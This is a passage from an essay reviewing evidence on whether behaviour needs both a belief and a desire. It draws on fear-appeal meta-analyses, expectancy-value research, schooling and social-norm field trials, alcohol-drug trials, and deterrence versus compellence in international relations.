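Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples, totaling 27,372 participants, and found that fear appeals worked whether or not the message said that the recommended act would help or that people could do it. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

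The teams disagree partly because they included different studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted any experiment that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one or with none, even if it didn't vary efficacy. Their figures of 0.43 and 0.21 therefore come largely from different experiments, which also differed in topic, audience and message quality.

The outcomes differed too. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample. But someone can disapprove of smoking without believing they could stop, so the two-cause model doesn't imply that a change of attitude needs efficacy. When the threat manipulation raised only the severity of the harm, the effect on intentions was clearly positive (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.39), but the interval for behaviour included zero (−0.08 to 0.42).

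Most importantly, readers may already believe they can avert a danger even if the message doesn't say so. Someone who reads about the dangers of tetanus probably knows already that there is a vaccine. Peters makes a similar point about undercooked chicken. People who hear that it is dangerous will probably stop eating it because avoiding it is easy, whereas quitting smoking is much harder. The positive effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found without efficacy statements is therefore compatible with the model. Their figures even fit multiplication quite well. The threat had about twice as much effect when the message mentioned efficacy, which is the result multiplying would give if readers of the other messages believed in the remedy about half as strongly.

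### Comparing groups within the same experiment

Tannenbaum and colleagues also list the effect of the threat in each sample. In 16 of the experiments, some participants received more encouraging information about the remedy than others, which gives 19 pairs of groups to compare. The threat had a larger effect in the higher-efficacy group in 16 of the 19 pairs. The average effect was 0.15 with lower efficacy and 0.66 with higher efficacy. Weighting larger groups more heavily changes these averages to 0.30 and 0.72.

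These averages are rough, because the experiments measured different outcomes and some of the lower-efficacy groups heard nothing about the remedy. But they are based on comparisons within each experiment, and they point to a larger interaction than the overall figures of 0.21 and 0.43 do. They also suggest that a threat usually has some effect when efficacy is low. The effect was negative in 9 of the 19 lower-efficacy groups, which is consistent with Witte's model, but most of those negative effects were small and could easily be due to chance.

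Smalec and Klingle's experiment (2000) tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. Some messages assured them that this would be easy and that they only had to talk to someone who was there to help. Others warned that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult. Making the threat stronger had an effect of 1.40 with the encouraging message and −0.60 with the discouraging one, but there were only 22 people on each side of this comparison.

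Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise found the opposite. The threat had an effect of 1.42 on women who heard nothing about efficacy, 1.22 on women who heard both that exercise prevents heart attacks and that they could easily take it up, and −0.11 on women who heard only that they could easily take it up. Each of these figures comes from 40 women, and no simple model explains the pattern.

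Experiments this small can't settle the matter individually. If a threat had an effect of 0.31 when efficacy was high and none when it was low, an experiment with four equal groups would need about 1,300 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Of the 19 pairs, 11 had fewer than 100 people. Only one, from an experiment by Duke and colleagues, had more than 1,300. The threat in that experiment had an effect of 0.41 alone and 0.67 alongside an efficacy message, so the two did interact, but the threat's effect without the message was still well above zero.

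### Whether the remedy works and whether one can do it

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy. They also left out attitudes and combined only effects on intentions and behaviour, from 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 with information that the recommended act works, and 0.18 without any information about whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the act made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it.

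This seems to count against Rogers and Witte, who thought that both kinds of efficacy were necessary. But people may already have believed that they could get a jab or use a condom, in which case the message added nothing. Bigsby and Albarracín also suggest that the statements about self-efficacy may have been less convincing. Only one of the 84 papers they included, Wurtele and Maddux's, varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy.

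Some messages said that the remedy was unreliable, and fear appeals still had an effect of 0.23 in those studies. This would be hard to reconcile with the model if people had believed that the remedy was useless, but the messages were often milder. One said that people can become infected with HIV even if they use a condom. A reader can accept this and still think that condoms prevent most infections. Bigsby and Albarracín also point out that researchers may have written more persuasive messages for the frightening condition than for the comparison.

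Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that varied efficacy directly. Adding efficacy information to a frightening message had an effect of 0.79, and the result was similar whether the information covered response efficacy alone or both kinds. Because this analysis left out people who had received less frightening messages, it can't show whether the information would have helped them just as much. An earlier meta-analysis by de Hoog and colleagues (2007) tested for interactions between threat and response efficacy. The estimates ran from 0.09 to 0.14, and none was clearly different from zero.

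Experimenters can also struggle to change either state much. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article raised participants' sense of threat from 16.53 to 16.86, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Their belief that the recommended measures worked didn't change detectably. Intentions to follow the measures were almost the same in the high-threat and low-threat groups, but with such small changes in threat and perceived efficacy, the study was unlikely to detect an interaction between them.

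### Expectancy and value

Educational psychologists have tested a similar idea on schoolwork. In expectancy-value theory, expectancy is how well a student expects to do, and value is how much the student enjoys the subject or cares about it. The original theory multiplied the two, so a student would be highly motivated only if both were high. Researchers using the modern version, associated with Eccles and Wigfield (*From Expectancy-Value theory to Situated Expectancy-Value Theory*, 2020), generally add them instead. Nagengast, Marsh and colleagues (*Who Took the "×" out of Expectancy-Value Theory?*, 2011) note that the multiplied term, called the interaction, had disappeared from published research more than 25 years earlier.

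Rating scales make it hard to test a product of expectancy and value. Suppose one student sees no chance of success but cares as much as possible, while another sees a slight chance and cares slightly. If the answers run from 0 to 6, the first student scores 0 × 6 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 = 1. If the same answers run from 1 to 7, the scores become 1 × 7 = 7 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the order reverses. Researchers can avoid this problem by including expectancy and value separately in the equation as well as their product. Shifting the scale then changes the weights on the separate terms but not the weight on the product.

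A scale that stretches or squeezes differences is harder to correct for. In the invented post office example, the shares who go are 4, 16, 16 and 64 per cent. If people instead rated their motivation, and each quadrupling added two points to the rating, the four groups might average 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the effects would appear to add exactly. But stretching the scale could not create a difference between two equally motivated groups, so the strict claim that a desire does nothing without the belief is easier to test than the claim that the two multiply.

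Measurement error makes an interaction between expectancy and value even harder to detect. If the two are unrelated and 80 per cent of the variation in each score reflects real differences between students, only about 64 per cent of the variation in their product does. Students also tend to enjoy what they are good at, so few have the combination of high expectancy and low value that would reveal an interaction. Newer studies use latent-variable models, which estimate each state from several questions and allow for error in the answers.

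Nagengast and colleagues analysed answers from 398,750 students aged 15 in 57 countries. Students' confidence in science, their enjoyment of it and the interaction between the two all predicted how much they took part in science activities and whether they planned a scientific career. But in a sample that large, even a correlation of about 0.003 can be statistically significant by the usual test, so significance alone doesn't show that the interaction matters much in practice.

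Trautwein, Marsh and colleagues (2012), in *Probing for the multiplicative term in modern expectancy–value theory*, found an interaction for school achievement as well. FORRT's record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the result, by Meyer and colleagues in 2019, and classifies the outcome as mixed, although the new results supported the original overall.

The interaction between expectancy and value may depend on age. In *Testing the generalizability of the multiplicative effects of expectancy and value*, the two strengthened each other's effect on later achievement among about 10,700 American tenth-graders, but not among about 9,680 third-graders. The interaction may also depend on the kind of value, as Zhang, Zhan and Wan (2025) report for science learning in *Synergistic or compensatory*. In a compensatory interaction, one state makes up for a lack of the other. This makes sense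 for a student who enjoys experiments for their own sake, since she can get what she wants from a lesson without expecting a good mark.

*Motivation and Academic Achievement in K–12 Advanced Learners* (2026) combined 32 studies of 23,340 students and found that achievement correlated 0.30 with expectancy and 0.12 with value. Separate correlations like these can arise whether the effects of expectancy and value add or multiply, so they don't settle which is the case.

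Most of this research also observes students without changing their expectancy or value. Confidence can improve a student's marks, but good marks can also make a student more confident. In *Expectancy and intrinsic value*, Putwain and Mallaburn (2026) measured motivation and achievement twice each among 1,239 students to examine influence in both directions.

The two-cause model requires a belief about how much difference an action will make. Even a perfect measure of expectancy would not quite measure that belief, because expectancy is how well people expect to do. Suppose a student thinks she has a 95 per cent chance of passing whether or not she studies. Her expectancy is high, and she may care a great deal about passing, but she has no reason to study. Another student thinks studying would raise his chance from 20 to 60 per cent. His expectancy is lower, but he has a much better reason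 to study.

### How strictly the model holds

Fear appeals are the better test, because experimenters assign the messages and efficacy is close to the belief that the action works. The results fit multiplying motive and belief better than adding them, but they don't support the strict rule that a stronger motive does nothing without the belief. That rule applies only to someone who is certain the action is useless, and few messages produce such certainty. An experiment could test the rule more directly by offering a remedy that participants had already seen fail, then varying how much they wanted to avoid the harm.

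For a persuader, the size of the difference matters more than whether the weaker effect is exactly zero. In the 19 pairs, the threat had two to five times as much effect when efficacy was higher, depending on the averaging method. A neighbour who gives Anne a better reason to send her parcel may get her out of the house even if she has doubts about the opening hours, but he is more likely to succeed if he also tells her that the office is open.

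## Field trials that change a belief or a want

In the fear-appeal experiments, researchers tried to supply both the motive and the belief. Most field trials change only one and leave the other as it is. On the two-cause model, a trial that gives people a new belief should change what they do only if they already have the desire and the means to act on it.

### What schoolboys thought school was worth

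Around 2000, at least 80 per cent of young people in the Dominican Republic finished primary school, but only 25 to 30 per cent finished secondary school. Men in their thirties who had stopped after secondary school earned 41 per cent more than those who had stopped after primary school. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), Jensen tested whether boys were leaving school because they didn't know about this difference in earnings.

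In 2001 he surveyed 2,250 boys in the last year of compulsory schooling, 15 from each class list he sampled. On average, they expected secondary school to add 329 pesos (about $20) to their monthly pay, but the difference among workers he surveyed was 1,299 pesos. About 42 per cent of the boys expected no gain at all. At a randomly chosen half of the schools, the interviewer finished by reading out the average earnings of men with each level of education, then repeated the main figures.

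Four to six months later, the gain these boys expected had risen by 366 pesos more than the gain the other boys expected. Over the next four years, they completed an average of 0.20 more years of school than the others. The following autumn, 59 per cent of them went back to school, compared with 55 per cent of the other boys. Of these boys, 32 per cent finished secondary school, compared with 30 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

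The average conceals a large difference between richer and poorer families:

| Effect of the information | Poorer half | Better-off half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly gain from secondary school | +344 pesos | +386 pesos |
| Returned to school the next year | +1 point | +7 points |
| Finished secondary school | −1 point | +5 points |
| Years of school completed | +0.04 | +0.33 |

The poorer and better-off boys changed their beliefs about how much schooling raises pay by about the same amount, but only the better-off boys stayed in school longer. This is what we would expect if the poorer boys lacked something else they needed, and Jensen's explanation is that their families couldn't afford school or borrow to pay for it. He didn't have to make the boys want higher pay, because presumably nearly all of them already did.

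The comparison between the poorer and richer halves is weaker evidence than the overall result. Jensen didn't randomise separately by income, and he could rule out equal effects only for years of schooling. The poorer boys also expected a smaller gain from school to begin with, 231 pesos compared with 417. If both groups' expectations rose by a similar amount, the poorer boys would expect about 575 pesos and the others about 800, so some of the poorer boys may still have thought school wasn't worth the cost. Jensen replies that expectations predicted schooling less well among the poor in general, though that difference was also uncertain.

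Jensen tried to check whether the new belief was responsible by looking only at boys whose expected gain had risen by less than 1,000 pesos. The effect on their schooling was 0.13 years. He calls this extremely small, but it is about two thirds of the effect for all the boys, and most of the boys who heard the figures were in this group. The check also compares boys according to how they responded, which undoes some of the benefit of randomising. Jensen accepts that the interviewers might have encouraged boys to stay on, or that the figures might have made boys more certain of their estimates without changing them. The trial shows that the conversation kept boys in school, probably by changing their beliefs about pay.

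It also matters which belief changed. Of the 366 pesos, 284 came from boys lowering their estimate of what they would earn without secondary school, and only 82 from raising their estimate of what they would earn with it. Jensen points out that the lower estimate made leaving school less attractive straight away, while higher pay after secondary school was years off.

Reading out wages can help only where people are wrong about them. Berry and Coffman (2012) surveyed another population and found that people's beliefs about how wages rise with schooling were quite accurate, but that people greatly underestimated the chance of having a job at all, especially for the highly educated. These people would have learned little from Jensen's script, but a sentence about employment might have helped.

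### What husbands thought other husbands thought

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020) changed a belief about other people's opinions. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters guessed too low.

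Bursztyn and colleagues then told half of the men the true number. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who had not been told, 23 per cent chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had.

The correction raised the share who signed up from 21 to about 33 per cent among men who had guessed too low, but made no difference among the rest. If the announcement had worked by making the subject seem important, or by hinting at what the researchers wanted, it should have influenced both groups. This is a better check than Jensen's because the men guessed before they heard the number.

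Three to five months later, the men who had heard the number were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (up 10 points from 6 per cent) and had been to an interview (up 5 points from 1 per cent). More of the wives also had jobs, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A husband's change of mind can make it easier for his wife to apply, but she still needs an employer to offer her a job.

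Most of the men already approved of women working, and the effect was just as large among those men alone, so the desire seems to have been there from the start. They apparently held back because they expected their neighbours to disapprove. In the threshold model, where a person acts if p × v exceeds c, the correction lowered c without persuading these men that a job would be good for their wives.

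Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, so some may have changed their minds about women working as well as about what their neighbours thought. Among the 65 men who had at first disagreed with women working, sign-ups rose from 11 per cent to about 22 per cent. The group is too small to show whether that rise is real. If it is, these men may have adopted the majority view, or may only have cared what the majority thought of them.

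A second experiment gave information to women directly. A survey company offered about 300 women, who had shown interest in making survey calls from home, a choice between that job and a similar one interviewing people in shopping centres, which paid 20 per cent more and covered travel costs. Before they chose, the company told a random group that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of the women who weren't told this, 18 per cent chose the job outside the home, and the information raised that share by 15 percentage points. According to company records, it also raised the share who turned up for work by 11 points, from 15 per cent. All the women wanted work and were offered the higher wage and free travel, so learning what other people thought had a good chance of changing their choice.

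A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. The students' answers about how a mother's job affects her family followed a markedly different pattern. So someone who learns that his neighbours approve of women working may still have other worries about it.

### Why information usually achieves little

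Both trials seem to conflict with a large review. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, collected meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour and ranked the targets of those attempts by their effect on behaviour. Among targets within the individual, changing knowledge had the least effect, and changing beliefs did little better.

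The review reports its averages as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the chance that someone does it divided by the chance that they don't. An odds ratio of 2 means the programme doubled the odds. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean for an action that 30 per cent of people would take without the programme.

| Target of the programme | Average odds ratio | Share who act, starting from 30% |
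|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 32% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 38% |
| Whether others approve | 1.53 | 40% |
| Attitude to the behaviour | 2.09 | 47% |
| Material incentives | 2.47 | 51% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 53% |
| Access | 4.89 | 68% |

On this scale, Jensen's information had an odds ratio of about 1.2 for returning to school, close to the review's average for knowledge. The correction in Riyadh had an odds ratio of about 1.6 for signing up, close to the average for programmes about what others approve of. The two trials look impressive despite their average effects because a few sentences cost so little to deliver, and because the effects were much larger among people who had both something to learn and a way to act on it.

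The two-cause model predicts small average effects when a campaign informs everybody. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 already act, 60 lack the desire or the means, and the other 10 would act if they had the right belief. A message that convinced everyone would raise the share who act from 30 to 40 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.56. If it convinced only half of those 10, the share would be 35 per cent and the odds ratio 1.26. We would see an average odds ratio of 1.11 if only about 2 people in 100 both lacked the belief and were open to persuasion.

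Sometimes the information is also irrelevant to why people act as they do. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that facts about alcohol may make no difference to someone who drinks because their friends do. And sometimes changing a belief has little effect on what people do. A student can accept that she could become good at mathematics and still not want to. Programmes that teach students that their abilities can grow had an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations on academic performance, even in experiments that did change what students believed.

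The review also warns against judging a belief by how well it predicts behaviour. People who know more about finance tend to manage their money better, with a correlation of 0.29. But the correlation is only 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour after the knowledge, which suggests that people learn about finance partly by dealing with money. Jensen's trial is a rare case in which the correlation did not overstate the effect of the belief. Among the boys who heard nothing about wages, an extra 1,000 pesos of expected gain was associated with 0.37 more years of school. At that rate, a rise of 366 pesos should have added about 0.14 years. The trial found 0.20, but the two figures are too uncertain to tell apart.

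The ranking's categories describe programmes, and Albarracín and colleagues acknowledge that a programme aimed at one target may change several, so the ranking does not show that beliefs matter less than desires. The men in Riyadh learned a fact about their neighbours, which is a change of belief in the causal theory but would fall under norms in the review. Someone who hears about a cash reward or a new clinic down the road also gains a belief. The meta-analyses cover different behaviours too, so the gap between two rows of the table partly reflects which actions researchers chose to study.

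Access, which is at the top of the ranking, is harder to fit into a model where only beliefs and desires cause action. It means making an action easier, for example by providing transport to a vaccination site or opening one nearby, and it roughly doubles the share of people who get the vaccine. Giving people general information about vaccines had almost no effect on uptake (an odds ratio of 1.04), and neither did correcting misinformation (0.94). Many people apparently already have a strong enough belief and desire to act, and are waiting for the action to become easier. The poorer boys in Jensen's study may have been in this position after they heard the figures.

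### A drug that reduces craving

The most direct way to test whether changing a want changes behavior is to change the want without giving the person a reason. Semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, may do this. Patients who took it to lose weight began to report that they had also lost interest in alcohol.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people weekly injections of either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. They excluded anyone seeking treatment or trying to cut down. Any drop in drinking is therefore less likely to have come from a decision to drink less, although the participants knew they were in a trial.

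Each week, participants rated their craving on a scale from 0 to 30 and recorded what they drank. Craving fell more with semaglutide than with the placebo, and so did the number of drinks people had on days when they drank. But the semaglutide group drank on just as many days. In a laboratory session near the end, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink and paid them to put off starting. Semaglutide didn't affect whether they drank or how long they waited. Among those who drank, the semaglutide group had less alcohol over the next two hours, with a medium to large effect. But this comparison left out people who chose not to drink, so only 25 provided complete data for it.

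In this trial, the drug seems to have changed how much people drank once they started, but not whether they started. The effect on drinks per calendar day was not statistically clear. That figure is drinks per drinking day multiplied by the share of days with any drinking, so there was probably a real reduction that was too small for a trial of 48 people to detect.

In a later, larger trial, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) studied 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and were seeking treatment for their drinking. Participants received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, with a much higher target dose than in the earlier trial, and all were offered up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The share of heavy drinking days (at least 60 grams of alcohol for men or 48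 for women) fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with the placebo. After adjustment for each person's starting level, the difference was 13.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0), or about four days a month.

The fall in the placebo group is almost twice as large as the difference the drug made. The therapy and the decision to seek help may each explain some of it. The Copenhagen patients already wanted to drink less, which conflicted with their desire to drink, so a drug that weakened that desire would have made it easier for them to cut down. Semaglutide also reduced heavy drinking days among Hendershot and colleagues' volunteers, who weren't planning to cut down, which suggests that the drug's effect doesn't depend on wanting to drink less.

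Whether it works by reducing desire is less certain. A third trial, by Schacht and colleagues, tested semaglutide tablets for 24 weeks. It included 135 people, according to *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, a review of such trials. According to Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, the tablets reduced heavy drinking days and the craving people reported in daily life. They had no clear effect on the trial's main measure, the craving people felt when researchers exposed them to alcohol cues in a laboratory. According to Klausen and colleagues, in an earlier trial exenatide, a related drug, dampened the response to alcohol cues in parts of the brain involved in reward, but the patients taking it as a whole had no fewer heavy drinking days than those on the placebo.

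These results can be reconciled if "craving" covers several states. The want set off by a picture of a beer may differ from the want that keeps someone drinking after the third glass, and the drugs may affect the second more. Alternatively, people may judge their craving partly from their behaviour. Someone who has drunk less this week may conclude that she must have wanted alcohol less. In that case, lower craving could be a result of drinking less, and it is hard to tell from the weekly ratings which came first.

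Singh and Das also list explanations that don't involve craving. Semaglutide slows the emptying of the stomach and often causes nausea, so people may stop after two drinks because they feel full or sick. If they learn to expect this, the drug is changing what they believe a third drink will do to them. To separate the explanations, Singh and Das recommend measuring nausea, comparing semaglutide with other treatments that cause similar weight loss, and following people after they stop taking it.

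Participants in these placebo-controlled trials weren't told what they were getting, but some probably guessed correctly, because semaglutide has effects that people notice. In Hendershot and colleagues' trial, the group who took it lost 5 per cent of their weight, while the placebo group's weight stayed the same. Someone who thinks she is taking a drug that stops people wanting alcohol may drink less for that reason, which is the explanation that blinding should rule out.

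### Disulfiram and the expected consequence of drinking

Disulfiram, a much older drug for alcohol use disorder, blocks an enzyme that the body needs to break down alcohol. A person who drinks while taking it soon becomes flushed and sick, with a pounding heart. The drug isn't meant to make alcohol less appealing, so a patient may want a drink as much as ever but refuse it because she believes it would make her sick.

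Disulfiram is hard to test against a placebo. In a blinded trial, nobody knows who has the real pill, so both groups have reason to fear drinking. If that fear is what keeps people sober, both groups should do equally well, and the trial will find no effect. A 2014 meta-analysis by Skinner and colleagues found this pattern. Disulfiram did better than the comparison treatments by 0.70 standard deviations in open trials, where patients knew what they were taking, but no better in blinded trials.

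Blinding can help to show whether a drug changes a desire or a belief. A drug that acts on desire should work whether or not people know they are taking it, while one that acts through an expected consequence should lose its advantage over placebo in a blinded trial, where both groups expect the same consequence. The comparison is imperfect because open trials are more prone to bias. For instance, patients who know they are on the real treatment may report less drinking than they actually did.

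Fuller and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the threat itself in an American trial published in 1986. They assigned 605 male veterans to a normal dose of disulfiram, a dose too small to cause a reaction, or no disulfiram. The men on the tiny dose faced the threat without the drug's effect. All the men received counselling. About a fifth stayed completely sober for a year, with no reliable difference between the groups. So the threat, at least as these men understood it, didn't add much to counselling. Patients can escape the threat by not taking the pill, and in all three groups the men who kept taking their assigned treatment were more likely to stay sober.

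Among the men who drank and completed all their interviews, those on the normal dose reported drinking on 49 days in the year, compared with 75 on the tiny dose and 87 on none. Perhaps they learned more from one bad reaction than they could from any warning. But this comparison covers only men who had started drinking again, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Learning to like or dislike something

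Psychologists also try to change wants by association. In evaluative conditioning, people repeatedly see something alongside things they already like or dislike, and come to like or dislike it too. Advertisers do something similar when they show a drink next to happy people on a beach. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Hofmann and colleagues estimated the average effect on liking at about half a standard deviation.

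Psychologists disagree about whether pairing a drink with pleasant pictures makes people like it more when they haven't noticed the pairing. If it does, it would be a rare case of changing what people like without first changing a belief. If it works only on people who notice, they may be inferring that the drink is good, or that the experimenter expects them to say so.

The best-known evidence for learning without awareness comes from a 2001 experiment by Olson and Fazio. Participants watched a stream of images for particular targets. Two cartoon characters also appeared in the stream, one paired with pleasant words and pictures and the other with unpleasant ones. Participants who seemed not to have noticed the pairings still preferred the character shown with pleasant items. Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 1,478 participants. They found a small effect when they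 identified unaware participants by the original method, and none when they used any of three other methods. The original result may therefore have come from participants whose awareness of the pairings the original method failed to detect.

Even a clear link between noticing the pairings and liking wouldn't prove that a belief causes the liking, because people who pay close attention to the screen will remember the pairings better and may also pick up more of the feeling that goes with them.

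Some conditioning experiments plainly target beliefs as well as wants. In a 2011 experiment by Hollands and colleagues, participants who saw snacks paired with unpleasant pictures of the effects of a bad diet were more likely to choose fruit afterwards. A picture of heart disease next to a packet of crisps may make the crisps less appealing, but it also gives people a reason to believe that crisps are bad for the heart. Pairing the crisps with something equally unpleasant but unrelated to health, such as a dirty sink, would be a better test of conditioning.

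Effects on behaviour outside the laboratory appear to be slight. Albarracín and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which many techniques for changing people's automatic reactions to things succeeded, but those that tried to weaken an association had a negligible effect on what people did (−0.10 standard deviations).

### Paying people to act

Offering people money, such as ten pounds for Anne to go to the post office, changes what they believe an action will bring but relies on a desire they already have. The effect varies with the behaviour. In the meta-analyses that Albarracín and colleagues collected, payments had a medium effect on substance use (0.70 standard deviations) and a small one on saving energy (0.36). For Covid vaccination, the odds ratio was 1.44, on the border between what they call negligible and small. The distinction between paying people and giving them access is also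 unclear. Their review counts a tax on alcohol as a reduction in access, though it could equally be called a financial penalty.

Payments can supply the means as well as a motive. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school. According to Jensen, it raised boys' ninth-grade enrolment from 60 to 66 per cent, close to the effect his information had on better-off boys. But PROGRESA helped the poorest families, the kind his information didn't help, and it cost nearly 0.2 per cent of Mexico's national income.

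We can't tell from that result whether the families sent their sons to school to earn the money or because the money made school affordable. Giving other families the same amount with no conditions would show which it was. If their sons enrolled just as often, the families had lacked the money for school; otherwise, they had needed an incentive.

If money was people's only reason to act, they should go back to what they did before once the payments stop. If they carry on, something else must have changed. They may have found out that the action was easier than they thought, come to enjoy it, or formed a habit.

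Jensen suggests that information has an advantage over paying families for attendance, because it makes boys want schooling rather than the cash. Payment for attendance does not give a family a reason to make a child study. Among the boys still enrolled that autumn, those who had heard the figures spent about 11 minutes a week longer on homework.

### From intention to action

People who have the right belief and the right desire, and who have decided to act, often still don't. The main experimental evidence is Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, a fairly large rise in intentions, 0.66 standard deviations, led to a change of only 0.36 standard deviations in behaviour.

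These experiments can't show which mental state was responsible for the effect. A treatment could have strengthened an intention by giving people a belief, a desire, or both, and it could also have changed behaviour in ways that bypassed the intention. The experiments do show how much smaller the change in behaviour can be than the change in intention. A study that measures only intentions, as many persuasion experiments do, will therefore tend to overstate how well a message changes behaviour.

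A later meta-analysis of exercise studies, by Rhodes and de Bruijn in 2013, found that 42 per cent of people intended to be active and were, while 36 per cent intended to be active but weren't. Another 21 per cent didn't intend to be active and weren't, and only 2 per cent were active without intending to be. A larger update by Feil and colleagues in 2023 again found that nearly half of those who intended to be active weren't.

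The 2013 figures show the same asymmetry as the two-cause model. About 54 per cent of people with an intention were active, compared with about 9 per cent of those without one, so an intention was nearly necessary for being active but far from sufficient. However, nobody assigned these intentions at random, and people who already exercise are more likely both to intend to exercise and to do it.

Some people who fall short lack the means, like the poorer boys in Jensen's trial. Others forget to act, or put it off until it is too late. A plan that names the occasion, such as "when I have finished breakfast, I will walk to the post office", can help them. In 94 tests that Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed in 2006, plans of this kind improved the chance of reaching a goal by 0.65 standard deviations. Such a plan gives Anne no new reason to go and no new information about the opening hours. If she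 already says she means to post the parcel, asking her what time she will leave may help more than another argument for sending it.

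## Starting and stopping behaviour outside the laboratory

If an action needs both a belief and a desire, it should often be easier to keep people from doing something than to get them to do it. Military strategists have long believed something similar about threats between countries, though for different reasons.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something, while compellence uses a threat to make an opponent do something. He thought compellence was usually harder. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it by leaving them to decide whether to crash into him. To make him move by threatening to hit his car, another driver has to go too fast to stop but still leave him enough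 time to get out of the way.

The driver who has parked can also wait for ever, while a compellent threat needs a deadline. If the deadline is too soon, the opponent can't meet it, and if it is too far off, the opponent has no need to comply. The demand is also often less clear. "Stop where you are" is simple, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. An opponent who goes back also has to trust that a second demand won't follow.

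Finally, giving in to a compellent threat is easier to see than giving in to a deterrent one. If China leaves an island alone, it can say that it never meant to attack just then. But after President Kennedy demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, the Soviets could hardly claim that they had been about to do so anyway.

None of these reasons depends on an action needing two mental states. Both kinds of threat give the opponent one new belief, about what will happen if it disobeys. Suppose a government would gain 10 by seizing an island and lose 40 if another country attacked it in response. A threat to attack will deter the government if it thinks the chance of an attack is more than 25 per cent. If the government already holds the island and would lose 10 by leaving, a threat to attack unless it leaves will work above the same 25 per cent. *Deterrence, Compellence,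 and Prospect Theory* (2004) similarly argues that expected utility theory contradicts the conventional view that deterrence takes less effort than compellence.

The difference would have to come from something else, such as people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains. If giving up the island feels twice as bad as gaining it feels good, the government will leave only if it thinks an attack is more than 50 per cent likely.

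Schelling's point about visible submission suggests that a compellent threat can be fat-handed, because it gives the opponent both a reason to comply and a new desire not to look weak. The American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used to say that his country had no vital interest in Quemoy, an island near the Chinese coast, but couldn't let itself be pressured into leaving. More pressure from China therefore made the United States more determined to stay.

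Schelling also divides the cases differently from Wu and colleagues. He noted that making an opponent stop something it is already doing partly resembles compellence. He would therefore place getting the monkey off its chair, which Wu and colleagues count as preventing an action, closer to compellence.

### Counting the threats that worked

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one country demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41 per cent). Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had earlier studied 58 crises in which one country tried to deter an attack on another by threatening to defend it, and counted 34 successes (59 per cent). These figures seem to confirm that deterrence is easier than compelling a change.

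But the deterrence figure is very uncertain. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) recounts that Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same crises and accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence, at most two of them successful. The two teams agreed on what deterrence was but disagreed about what counted as evidence that a country had seriously intended to attack or defend.

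A larger problem is that deterrence often works before there is anything to count. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) point out that by the time a crisis breaks out, general deterrence, the kind that keeps anyone from making a challenge at all, has already failed. Researchers who study crises are therefore looking at the opponents who were hardest to deter. Fearon showed that this can make strong threats look weak. In the following example, with invented numbers, 100 countries would like to attack each of two defenders:

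| | Defender looks determined | Defender looks hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Never start a crisis | 90 | 20 |
| Start a crisis | 10 | 80 |
| Back down after an explicit threat | 2 | 40 |
| Success rate of explicit threats | 20% | 50% |
| Never attack | 92 | 60 |

The determined defender prevented many more attacks than the hesitant one, but the ten countries that challenged it anyway were unusually eager to fight. A researcher who looked only at crises would therefore wrongly conclude that the hesitant defender was better at deterrence.

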